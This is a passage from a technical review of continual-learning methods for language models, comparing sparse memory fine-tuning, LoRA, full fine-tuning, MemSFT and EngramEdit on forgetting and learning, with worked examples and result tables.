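The number moves by about 32 η in total, nine tenths of it after the slot has dropped off the list. A slope of 0.001 would produce the same movement, because AdamW divides out the slope's size. A slot that barely affected the loss would therefore move as far as one that affected it strongly.

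Weight decay changes even the slots that no batch reads. Its term, η λ w, doesn't depend on the slope, so it shrinks every stored vector a little at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay of 0.1, the vectors would shrink by about 40 percent over 10,000 steps, which would defeat much of the purpose of changing only 500 rows.

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, named the momentum problem "stale momentum". They trained a small network that keeps only its ten most active units for each input to recognise ten kinds of objects in pictures, two kinds at a time. After the last pair, the network classified 63 percent of all test pictures correctly when trained with SGD, 54 percent with momentum added, and 23 percent with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Part of the damage came from units that drifted until no input activated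 them. That can't happen in sparse memory fine-tuning, because the keys stay frozen and the model keeps reading the same slots. The risk is instead that stored vectors drift while other texts still depend on them.

Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method, and sparse memory fine-tuning caused less forgetting than LoRA and full fine-tuning. Switching it to SGD reduced forgetting further. According to *continual learning problem*, the model also learned as much with SGD as with AdamW in the end, provided the learning rate was very high, at 2 or 10.

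SGD did not help LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same way. With AdamW, both scored above 0.7 on the new facts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With SGD, they forgot less but reached at most 0.58 and 0.65, and a learning rate of 2 reduced both to about zero. Lin and colleagues therefore compared each method using its best optimizer. This is fair, but it means part of sparse memory fine-tuning's advantage in their main results comes from SGD and not from the choice of slots. They don't give separate figures for sparse memory fine-tuning with AdamW.

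Another option is to keep Adam but pause it for inactive weights. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), a paper on sparse networks used to interpret a model's internal vectors, uses a variant called SparseAdam. It updates a unit's weights and running averages only when the unit is active, which stops the drift in the table above. But when a slot becomes active again, its average may still point toward an older fact. *SingularClip* (2026), a paper on networks that lose their ability to learn, describes this as a general problem in continual learning, where averages from earlier tasks may even contradict the current one. SGD avoids this problem because it keeps no running averages.

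### Scoring slots by KL divergence

TF-IDF records whether a background batch read a slot, but not how often. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, proposed a score based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Each slot's score is its own contribution to that difference:

score(i) = p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)]

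Here p(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the current batch, as in TF-IDF, and q(i) is its share of the reads in the background. A slot's score is high when p(i) is both large and greater than q(i), and negative when p(i) is less than q(i).

The result depends on how one measures q. Goyal and colleagues calculated it from the number of background batches that read each slot:

q(i) = (n(i) + 1) / Σⱼ (n(j) + 1)

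A month later, the same four researchers changed this in Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They used b(i), the total number of reads of slot i across the whole background:

q(i) = (b(i) + 1) / Σⱼ (b(j) + 1)

Suppose a table has 1,000 slots, and the background consists of 100 batches with 1,000 reads each. A general slot is read 300 times in every batch, including the new one. A specific slot is read 50 times in the new batch but only once in the background. Each of the other slots appears in 50 background batches.

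| Rule | Score of the general slot | Score of the specific slot |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0 | 0.20 |
| KL, counting batches | 1.51 | 0.36 |
| KL, counting reads | 0.003 | 0.39 |

When the rule counts batches, the general slot scores highest, even though the new batch reads it exactly as often as every other batch does. The rule compares the slot's share of reads, 30 percent, with its share of batch appearances, 0.2 percent, and this mismatch makes the slot look unusually important to the new batch. Counting reads for both shares removes the problem. Goyal and colleagues don't report which slots their rule chose, so it is unclear how often this happened, but their version could select the slots that the method is supposed to leave alone.

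Even with the corrected background, KL and TF-IDF rank slots differently. Doubling a slot's reads, with the total unchanged, doubles its TF-IDF score because the logarithm depends only on the background. In the KL rule, the reads also appear inside the logarithm. If a slot has 0.1 percent of the background reads, raising its share of the batch from 0.2 to 0.4 percent quadruples its KL score. The KL rule therefore concentrates more on the slots that the batch reads most. It can also select a slot that every background batch reads once or twice and the new batch reads hundreds of times, while that slot's TF-IDF score is zero.

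Goyal and colleagues tested both rules on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, after replacing three of its feed-forward networks with memory layers. When the model learned TriviaQA facts, TF-IDF better preserved its answers to NaturalQuestions. When it learned from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, KL gave more stable results. They attribute the TriviaQA result to a conflict between strong gradients and a KL constraint that keeps the model near the background distribution. But the formula contains no such constraint and only ranks slots, placing highest those whose use departs most from the background. The paper also gives both 10,000 and 20,000 as the number of examples used to adapt the new layers, so it provides only weak evidence for either rule.

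Gupta and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 60,000 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA dataset. They built three versions. The first replaced the feed-forward networks with memory layers. The second kept those networks and added memory layers, whose output had a small fixed weight. The third was like the second, except that training could adjust the weight. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and accuracy on TriviaQA.

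| Version and rule | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Replacement, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Replacement, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Addition, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Addition, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Addition with adjustable weight, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
| Addition with adjustable weight, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |

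KL kept less TriviaQA knowledge than TF-IDF in all three versions, though the difference was negligible in one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps updating the same heavily read slots, some of which may also hold facts. They also write that KL keeps perplexity lower across the versions, but in the table KL's perplexity was slightly higher with replacement, and its largest advantage, 0.32, was smaller than the variation between TF-IDF's own runs. KL's clearest benefit was in learning. In the version with a fixed weight, KL gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, while TF-IDF learned almost nothing.

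These figures may not carry over to the model that Lin and colleagues used. Each of Gupta and colleagues' memory layers had only 16,384 slots and each token read 64 of them, so the average slot was read by one token in 256, compared with one in about 8,000 in Lin and colleagues' larger table. With so few slots, it is harder to find any that belong to one subject. Gupta and colleagues also trained with AdamW and blocked updates to unselected slots by setting their gradients to zero. Unless their code also paused the running averages and weight decay, which the paper does not mention, slots chosen for one batch kept changing during later ones. Both rules would then have changed more than the 512 slots per layer that they selected at each step, making any difference between the rules harder to see.

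## How much less does it forget than LoRA and full fine-tuning?

In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model that learned 1,000 trivia facts through sparse memory fine-tuning lost 11 percent of its score on NaturalQuestions. The loss was 71 percent with LoRA and 89 percent with full fine-tuning. When other researchers later added memory layers to an already trained model, it again forgot far less with the sparse method, but it also gained only about half as much on the new task as it did with LoRA.

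### A thousand facts in a row

Lin and colleagues wanted to simulate a deployed model that has to learn from very little data, such as a single message in which a user states a preference. They rewrote 1,000 TriviaQA questions as statements and trained on the facts one after another, with 64 paraphrases of one fact in each batch. This is a hard test for any method that changes shared weights. When a batch covers many subjects, a weight change that damages one of the answers raises the loss on that answer, and the gradient partly corrects the damage. A batch with a single fact provides no such correction for other facts, just as training on question B in the toy model did nothing to preserve the answer to question A.

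They scored the answers by F1, which measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, the ordinary transformer scored about 0.36 on the new facts and 0.14 on NaturalQuestions. These starting points are an inference from the paper's appendix, where seven runs with tiny learning rates all ended on exactly these scores and so had probably learned nothing. After training, all three methods scored above 0.7 on the new facts. If each percentage refers to the model's own starting score, the results on NaturalQuestions were roughly as follows:

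| Method | F1 before | Drop | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.14 | 89% | 0.015 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 71% | 0.04 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 0.14 to 0.17 | 11% | 0.125 to 0.15 |

The sparse row is a range because the model with the memory layer started somewhat higher than the ordinary one, and the appendix gives its final score only as below 0.15. Since that was after an 11 percent drop, its starting score must have been below 0.17.

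Lin and colleagues ran the sparse method at learning rates of 2 and 5. At the lower rate, the model kept more of its held-out scores and still learned the new facts at least as well as with LoRA or full fine-tuning. LoRA and full fine-tuning also did badly on a second test, which is GSM8K in the paper's chart and HellaSwag in its text.

The starting score of 0.14 is low, meaning the model could answer perhaps one NaturalQuestions item in seven. Facts that a small model can only just recall may be easier to dislodge than those a larger model knows well, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. It is also unclear how much of the loss was permanent, because Lin and colleagues did not try the brief retraining that brought back old facts in the experiment with invented biographies. Their 71 and 89 percent may include knowledge that the model still held but could no longer recall.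 A user would notice the loss either way, but if the knowledge was still there, the damage from LoRA and full fine-tuning could be repaired with brief retraining.

### Paragraphs from Wikipedia

Their second experiment used longer texts. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, some of which cite Wikipedia pages that contain the answer. Lin and colleagues chose 100 of these questions and split the cited pages into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. They used a technique called Active Reading to generate 64 synthetic variants of every chunk. They then took a gradient step on one chunk at a time, without shuffling.

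LoRA and full fine-tuning did much better on this material than on single facts, and their best settings matched the sparse method's score on the 100 questions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to variety, since 64 versions of a paragraph resemble the mixed text of pretraining more than 64 paraphrases of a sentence do. Both methods still lost more performance on the held-out probes than the sparse method did. The paper plots these results as curves without giving percentages. With only 100 questions, one answer can move the learning score by a full point, so small differences in learning mean little.

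How much LoRA and full fine-tuning forget depends heavily on how a developer presents the new material, and a stream of single facts is close to the worst case. A company that collects a month of new documents, shuffles them and trains on the mixture would probably see a smaller gap than 11 versus 71 percent. A company that wants its model to learn from each conversation as it happens would face the situation that Lin and colleagues simulated.

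### Learning plotted against forgetting

Settings that teach a model more new facts also tend to make it forget more, so comparing the methods at one setting each proves little. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the TriviaQA experiment with many settings and plotted each run's score on the new facts against its accuracy on HellaSwag.

| Method | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Four learning rates, from 0.000002 to 0.00005 |
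| LoRA | Ranks of 32, 128 and 256; four strengths for the added term; three learning rates; additions to all matrices or only to those in attention |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Six values of t, from 25 to 1,000 slots per batch; learning rates of 0.1 and 2 |

They report that the sparse method "Pareto dominates" the other two, meaning that for every LoRA or full fine-tuning run, some sparse run learned at least as much and forgot less. Within most methods, stronger settings increased both learning and forgetting, until even stronger settings reduced learning and increased forgetting further.

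The plot leaves out runs in which learning failed. For full fine-tuning, this removes every learning rate above 0.000005, since those runs ended below the untrained model on both tests. At most two of the four settings remain. Leaving these runs out doesn't favor the sparse method, because they would have made full fine-tuning look even worse. But two points are not much to base a curve on, and a learning rate between 0.000005 and 0.00002 might have done better than either. The sweep also used only one small model and one stream of facts.

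### Did LoRA and full fine-tuning get a fair chance?

The model with the memory layer scored higher before fine-tuning began. Lin and colleagues attribute this to better retention of facts during pretraining, an advantage Berges and colleagues had also found. Measuring each model's drop from its own starting score corrects for this on the probes, but not on the new facts, since the memory model may already have known more of the answers. LoRA and full fine-tuning also ran on a model without a memory layer, so the experiment compares combinations of architecture and update method. The memory layer can't explain the result by itself, because the same model forgot badly when training could change all its weights.

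The sparse method also used a different optimizer, SGD, while LoRA and full fine-tuning used AdamW. The appendix gives results for LoRA and full fine-tuning with SGD on the 1,000 facts, for each setting. For GSM8K it gives the loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Learning rate | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 64 or 128 | 0.00002 or 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
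| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 10 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 to 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
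| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | not stated | above 0.7 | below 0.15 | below 1.5 |

In LoRA's best run with SGD, the score on NaturalQuestions fell from 0.14 to 0.09, a drop of 36 percent instead of 71, but the model learned less of the new material. Full fine-tuning benefited little from switching to SGD. By the time it had learned about as much as LoRA, it had lost nearly two thirds of its NaturalQuestions score, and at its highest working learning rate it lost 93 percent. The sparse method learned more than any of these runs and kept its arithmetic loss below 1.5. The choice of optimizer can therefore explain part of the gap, but not most of it. The table has no results for learning rates between 0.2, which worked, and 2, which broke the model.

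The most important missing comparison is with replay, which mixes old text into the new training data. Lin and colleagues call replay popular and effective but reject it as wasteful, because a model that keeps learning must rehearse an ever larger body of old text. They also say it is hard to decide what to rehearse when models go through many rounds of training. These are good reasons to look for a better method in the long run, but weaker reasons to leave replay out of an experiment with a thousand short batches, where mixing some web text into each one would have added little computation. The sparse method also uses old data, in the form of 1,000 background batches, while LoRA and full fine-tuning used none. A fairer test would have trained them on the same 1,000 batches as well, which would probably have narrowed the gap, though nobody knows by how much.

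Both tasks also asked only for facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input without changing its weights, is already a natural alternative for facts. They hope sparse updates will help with skills, such as an agent learning to program better through experience, because it is harder to look up the right document for a skill. Their experiments didn't test this.

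### Adding memory to a finished model

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with a memory layer, but almost no released model has one of this kind. The researchers who proposed the KL rule therefore added memory layers to an already trained chat model, the small Qwen model mentioned earlier.

In their first paper, Goyal and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks in blocks 8, 12 and 16 with memory layers. The new layers were untrained, which immediately made the model's output worse, so they ran a "healing" stage that trained only those layers on chat replies. They then taught the model 1,000 TriviaQA questions, or material from SimpleQA, and compared sparse updates with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. With sparse updates, the model learned within a few hundred steps. Full fine-tuning learned little in the same time and raised the loss on GSM8K.

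This result agrees with Lin and colleagues about forgetting but not about learning. Lin's fully fine-tuned model learned the new facts well but failed on everything else, while here full fine-tuning failed at both learning and retention. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a large dense network needs more steps or data to converge. A badly chosen learning rate could also explain the result, and they report neither a learning rate nor a sweep. Their paper also gives its results only as curves and names HellaSwag as the target task in one place and TriviaQA in another. It is best read as showing that the procedure runs on an ordinary released model.

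The second paper, by Gupta and colleagues, is more careful. They trained on their 60,000 medical exam questions for three passes (about 11,000 steps), repeated each run with several random seeds, and included LoRA (rank 16, applied to all attention and feed-forward matrices). The figures below are averages over the seeds, and the sparse runs use the KL rule for choosing slots. The held-out tests are again perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on TriviaQA.

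| Method | Medical questions (%) | Gain | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) | Numbers updated per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | | 13.15 | 25.6 | |
| Sparse, memory added | 36.9 | 2.5 | 12.72 | 25.2 | 1.4 million |
| Sparse, memory added, adjustable weight | 37.8 | 3.4 | 13.14 | 22.3 | 1.4 million |
| Sparse, memory as replacement | 35.4 | 1.0 | 16.58 | 17.9 | 1.4 million |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 4.6 | 15.47 | 19.3 | 9 million |
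| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 5.4 | 18.91 | 16.3 | 494 million |

The model with memory added beside its feed-forward networks kept nearly all its trivia knowledge and became slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. LoRA lowered the TriviaQA score by 6.3 points and full fine-tuning lowered it by 9.3. Full fine-tuning also raised perplexity by 44 percent.

All the gains are small. With the KL rule, the sparse method gained 2.5 points on the medical test, or 25 more correct answers out of 1,000 questions. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing would score 25 percent. With Lin and colleagues' own TF-IDF rule, the same architecture gained 0.2 points, so it avoided forgetting because it learned almost nothing.

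### Why replacing a feed-forward network did more damage

In the Qwen experiments, replacing feed-forward networks produced the worst result of all the sparse versions. The replaced model predicted Wikipedia text worse than the LoRA model did and gained about a fifth as much on the medical questions. The reason lies in what the new layer does to the residual stream. With replacement, a block adds

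stream ← stream + memory output

and with addition it adds

stream ← stream + feed-forward output + α × memory output

where α is a small weight that starts at 0.01. The added memory therefore changes very little at first, and the rest of the network continues to receive nearly the same vectors as before. Replacement throws away three networks with about 39 million weights between them, together with whatever the model had stored there over the whole of its pretraining. Later blocks have learned to work with the output of those networks. The new memory layers begin with random contents, and Gupta and colleagues gave them two passes over 50,000 chat replies to make up for the loss. All the other weights stayed frozen during this stage, so the later blocks could not adapt to the new layers either.

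The medical training probably caused little of this damage. The two replaced models, one for each rule for choosing slots, ended with almost the same perplexity (16.58 and 16.50), as expected if most of the harm came before the rules had any effect. Lin and colleagues did not conclude that overwriting pretrained feed-forward networks is too destructive, although Gupta and colleagues say their own result matches such a conclusion. In Lin and colleagues' model, the memory layer also replaced a feed-forward network, but it was there from the start of pretraining, so the other blocks learned to work with it. Berges and colleagues trained their models the same way, and these outperformed ordinary transformers.

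Addition makes the Qwen model about 10 percent larger, compared with less than 3 percent for replacement, because it removes nothing from the model. The small weight also limits how much the model can learn through the memory. When Gupta and colleagues let training adjust the weight, the gain on the medical questions rose from 2.5 to 3.4 points, but the loss on TriviaQA rose from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

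### Less forgetting, but also less learning

The table shows that the sparse method forgot less than LoRA in runs where it had also learned less. Part of the difference would appear between any two methods if a researcher stopped one of them early. A rough correction is to divide the points lost on TriviaQA by the points gained on the medical questions:

| Method | Points lost on TriviaQA per point gained |
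|---|---|
| Sparse, memory added | 0.2 |
| Sparse, memory added, adjustable weight | 1.0 |
| LoRA | 1.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.7 |

The sparse method still comes out ahead, but much of its lead disappears in the run whose learning came closest to LoRA's. That run keeps a clear advantage on perplexity, which didn't change from the original model, while LoRA's rose by more than 17 percent. Dividing forgetting by learning is crude, because forgetting doesn't have to grow in proportion to learning. A better test would run LoRA with a lower learning rate, or stop it at 36.9 percent on the medical questions, and then measure the probes. Gupta and colleagues used one setting per method, so their results can't show whether the sparse method forgets less at equal learning. Lin and colleagues did compare the methods at similar levels of learning, and their sweep remains the best evidence that the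 advantage is real.

The Qwen comparison has another weakness, which its authors mention. The sparse models went through the extra stage of training on chat replies, and the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs did not. Training on medical exam questions is unlikely to make a model better at Wikipedia text, so the improvement in perplexity from 13.15 to 12.72 probably came from that earlier stage or from the 52 million added parameters. If so, it may hide some forgetting during the medical training. Checking this would require testing the model after the chat replies and again after the medical questions.

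### Keeping the new material in a separate model

Sparse memory fine-tuning confines new material to a few rows inside the model. In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead leave the original model unchanged and put the new material into a second language model that runs beside it. They call this second model a memory, but it is a complete 8-billion-parameter model with no table of slots.

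The memory model learns from questions and answers in one field, for example 500,000 examples from biology. For each token of each answer, the training program stores a vector that represents the text so far, together with the token that came next. For any point in an answer, the program can then look up the 2,047 most similar positions and turn the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution. The memory model learns to match this distribution and to predict the actual answer. Learning from the distribution gives it credit for several plausible tokens, while an ordinary training example gives credit for only one.

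To produce an answer, both models read the same input, and each predicts the next token. A small network called the router looks at the internal vectors of both models and at how confident each one is, and sets a weight λ between 0 and 1. The final probabilities are

p = (1 − λ) × p_original + λ × p_memory

If λ is 0, the output is identical to the original model's. The router trains on a mixture of examples from the new field and general instructions, and an extra loss term pushes λ up on text from the new field and down on general text.

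Wang and colleagues tested this on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Their general probes were five tests, covering mathematics, school and university subjects in Chinese and English, knowledge in many languages, and instruction following. The last of these, IFEval, gives the model requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and the score is the share of requests in which the reply meets every requirement. These are the results for the model with 14 billion parameters:

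| New field | Method | Result in the field | Average of general tests | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (score) | Original model | 6.6 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 41.2 | 51.8 | 18.9 |
| | LoRA | 32.1 | 73.6 | 44.0 |
| | MemSFT | 42.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Geoscience (error, lower is better) | Original model | 4.39 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.62 | 58.2 | 44.5 |
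| | LoRA | 0.80 | 74.6 | 81.7 |
| | MemSFT | 0.47 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Law (score) | Original model | 49.8 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
| | LoRA | 56.5 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| | MemSFT | 56.5 | 83.8 | 86.7 |

MemSFT learned at least as much as the other methods in each field and lost almost nothing on the general tests. The other methods badly damaged instruction following. After full fine-tuning on biology, the model met all the requirements of fewer than one in five requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the severity partly to the material, since many of the biology examples are DNA, RNA or protein sequences, which look nothing like ordinary conversation. The loss was about 15 points after training on the legal examples, which are in natural language. LoRA and full fine-tuning still damaged instruction following in every field, although no one had trained the model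 to ignore instructions.

LoRA reduced instruction following less in the larger model. After training on the biology task, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from about 84.5 to 32.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and to 71.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Full fine-tuning did not improve with size in the same way, and left the 32-billion-parameter model at 30.9. The researchers also attached the same biology memory to a 235-billion-parameter model. Its biology score rose from 1.1 to 42.1, while its IFEval score stayed at 84.8.

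They also tested a form of replay, which the work on sparse memory did not. They trained LoRA on the 500,000 biology examples mixed with an equal number of general instructions, which reduced the forgetting but did not remove it. The resulting model did worse than MemSFT both in biology and on the general tests. They also tried adding only a fraction of LoRA's update to the original weights. Some fractions gave a reasonable balance, but none came close to MemSFT. The replay result suggests that replay would also have narrowed the gap in the sparse memory experiments, but might not have closed it.

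These results depend on the router as well as the frozen weights, because the memory model was itself fine-tuned on narrow material and does poorly on general questions when it is weighted too heavily. When Wang and colleagues replaced the router with a constant λ of 0.7, the average on the general tests fell to 44.3, lower than after full fine-tuning. At a constant λ of 0.1, general performance held up at 83.2, but the biology score was 6.3, no better than the original model's. The router avoids this trade-off by changing λ from token to token. In one geoscience answer, it gave the memory model an average weight of 0.20 on function words and 0.99 on the numbers of the predicted profile. In an arithmetic problem, it gave the memory model a weight of about 0.03 on the numbers.

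Protection in MemSFT therefore depends on the router correctly identifying the kind of text, much as sparse memory fine-tuning depends on choosing slots that other text rarely reads. Both methods require developers to supply a sample of ordinary text that defines what should stay the same. The router's sample included more than 15,000 general instruction examples, and the general tests consist of similar requests. It is less certain how the router would handle a request that mixes the new field with something else, such as a legal question with strict formatting requirements.

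MemSFT also takes more compute to run, because a deployed system must evaluate an extra model with 8 billion parameters for every token, while a memory layer only fetches some rows. A memory model with 1.7 billion parameters takes less compute but learns less, scoring 30.4 on biology instead of 42.9. The comparison with LoRA may also somewhat favor MemSFT, because the researchers used the same rank-8 LoRA configuration for all the Qwen3 models instead of tuning it for each.

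Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with sparse memory fine-tuning, and no experiment on sparse memory has measured its effect on instruction following, as they did for other methods. Lin and colleagues used a pretrained base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues started from a chat model, but they tested it only on Wikipedia text and trivia, and they warn that instruction following, coding and multi-step reasoning may degrade differently. In Wang and colleagues' law experiment, the fully fine-tuned model lost 1.5 points on the Chinese exam questions and 15.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, so a test of knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

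## Do the changes stay contained as updates accumulate?

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, each training step changed at most 1 percent of the memory table. But the method selects slots separately for each batch and does not limit the total number changed, so a long enough run could change nearly every slot.

### From one step to a whole run

Multiplying the slots per step by the number of steps gives the total number of slot updates in each experiment. The last row counts only one of the three memory layers that Gupta and colleagues added to their Qwen model.

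| Experiment | Slots in the table | Slots changed per step | Steps | Slot updates in total | Average per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, single facts | about 1 million | 500 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 |
| Lin, Wikipedia paragraphs | about 1 million | 10,000 | 1,824 | 18 million | 18 |
| Gupta, medical questions | 16,384 | 512 | 11,250 | 5.8 million | 350 |

These totals count a slot each time a step changes it, so they are only upper bounds on the number of different slots changed. Learning the 1,000 facts changed at most half of the table. The other two runs made enough updates to change every slot many times.

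Neither paper reports how many different slots a run changed. If the rule had picked slots at random, training on the 1,000 facts would have changed about 40 percent of the table, and training on the Wikipedia paragraphs nearly all of it. The true numbers are probably lower, because similar texts lead to the same slots and the rule avoids slots that most background batches read. Gupta and colleagues list all 44 million stored numbers as trained, but that is the size of their tables, so it is only an upper limit on how many changed. Their sparse method changed far fewer numbers per step than LoRA, but it may have changed up to five times as many over the whole run.

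A token's lookup stays the same if none of its slots have changed, but this guarantee covers fewer tokens as updates accumulate. A token in Lin and colleagues' model reads up to 128 slots. If text used all slots equally often and each fact changed 500 slots that no earlier fact had changed, a token would have a 6 percent chance of reading a changed slot after one fact, 47 percent after ten and over 99 percent after a hundred. The slot-selection rule lowers these chances by favouring slots that ordinary text seldom reads. Still, after many updates, ordinary text is protected mainly because the changes it encounters are small, and much less because it avoids changed slots.

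The forgetting scores in the previous section come from the end of each run, so they already include this build-up. Neither group tested what would happen after 10,000 facts or a year of daily updates.

### How updates collide in a shared slot

A later update can also damage an earlier one, as in the toy model whose two questions shared a weight. In this example, questions A and B share a row of a memory table, and each also has its own row. The answer to a question is the sum of its two rows. All rows start at zero, and the correct answers are 1 for A and −1 for B. Training on one question changes both of its rows by the same amount.

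| | Shared row | A's own row | B's own row | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After then training on B | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Solving for both at once | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Here too, a solution for both questions exists, but there would be none if A and B read exactly the same rows with the same weights.

The slot-selection rule does little to prevent such collisions. It compares each batch with a background record that the program makes before fine-tuning and never updates. A slot that has already stored a new fact still looks unused in that record, so the rule may choose it again for a different fact. Adding each learned batch to the record would be an obvious remedy, but Lin and colleagues did not try it. They also report only one score for all 1,000 facts, so their results don't show how often later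 facts overwrote earlier ones.

Their model has one advantage here because it has a single memory layer and the blocks before that layer stay frozen. A given text therefore always reads the same slots, no matter how many updates are made, and updates can interfere with each other only by changing the stored vectors. With several memory layers, as in the Qwen model, a change in an early layer alters the vectors that reach later ones and may send a token to different slots there.

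Collisions are harder to avoid in ordinary weight matrices. *BetaEdit* (2026), a paper on making many edits in succession, reports that new edits become more likely to overlap with past ones as edits accumulate, and that a large cumulative change lowers a model's MMLU score until the model breaks down. Its method includes the keys of all earlier edits when calculating each new one, which steers the new change away from directions already in use.

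### Solving for many edits at once

EngramEdit, Cai and colleagues' method for conditional memory, uses the approach in the last row of the toy table. They tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in lookup tables. At each position, the model reads rows from these tables for the last two, three and four tokens.

To change a fact, such as a person's employer, the program goes through four stages:

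1. **Rewording.** The model writes four other phrasings of the request, because different words lead to different rows.
2. **Target.** The program looks at the last token of the person's name in each phrasing, where the memory supplies a vector h. It searches for one vector δ that, added to h in all the phrasings, makes the model predict the new answer. Penalties keep δ small and keep the model's continuation of "*[name]* is a" close to what it was. No weights change at this stage.
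3. **Mapping.** The program lists which rows each phrasing reads at that position, for a batch of 100 edits together.
4. **Joint solution.** It finds the changes u to all these rows that best produce the targets.

Treating the memory's output as a sum of rows, the last stage minimizes

Σₚ ‖ Σⱼ Aₚⱼuⱼ − δₚ ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

where Aₚⱼ is 1 if phrasing p reads row j and 0 otherwise, and δₚ is the target for phrasing p. The first term measures how far the changes miss their targets. The second makes large changes costly, with a separate penalty λⱼ for each row. This problem has exactly one solution, which a computer can find directly by solving a system of linear equations.

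The penalty is higher for short phrases and for phrases that are common in Wikipedia, since unrelated text is more likely to read their rows. With Cai and colleagues' settings, an edit with a single phrasing made of rare words would divide the required change like this:

| Row for the last | Penalty λ | Share of the required change |
|---|---|---|
| two tokens | 0.41 | 8% |
| three tokens | 0.11 | 31% |
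| four tokens | 0.06 | 57% |

The shares total 96 percent because the penalties leave a small part of the target unmet. If the two-token phrase were among the most common, its penalty would rise to 0.86 and its share would fall to 4 percent.

Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on the side effects. If Δh is the change in the memory's output at a random position in unrelated text, then

average of ‖Δh‖² ≤ s × Σⱼ pⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

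where pⱼ is the chance that such a position reads row j, and s is the largest number of changed rows that one position can read, here three. The change at any position is a sum of at most s of the vectors u, and the squared length of such a sum is never more than s times the sum of their squared lengths. A row that one position in a million reads therefore adds a thousand times less to the limit than an equally changed row that one in a thousand reads. A similar argument works for the mixture of stored vectors in a memory layer with frozen keys.

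As Cai and colleagues note, this limit covers the memory's output and not the model's predictions, which can change sharply after a small shift. It is an average, so the output may change a great deal on a few texts. It also assumes plain addition, whereas DeepSeek's and Qwen's models gate their rows. Each newly edited row adds a term to the sum, so the limit loosens as edits accumulate.

### Edits compared with naive memory fine-tuning

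Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and compared EngramEdit with two versions of plain gradient training of the memory. One changed the rows for every token in the prompt, and the other changed only the rows read at the end of the subject's name. They used two sets of edits, CounterFact and ZsRE. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones, and a test succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. ZsRE is a set of factual questions, scored by the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly. The "unrelated" tests use similar facts about other subjects for CounterFact and questions from NaturalQuestions for ZsRE.

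| Method | CounterFact: edited prompts | Unseen wordings | Unrelated | ZsRE: edited prompts | Unseen wordings | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Naive, all tokens | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 33.7 |
| Naive, subject only | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Naive, subject only, with rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 37.7 |
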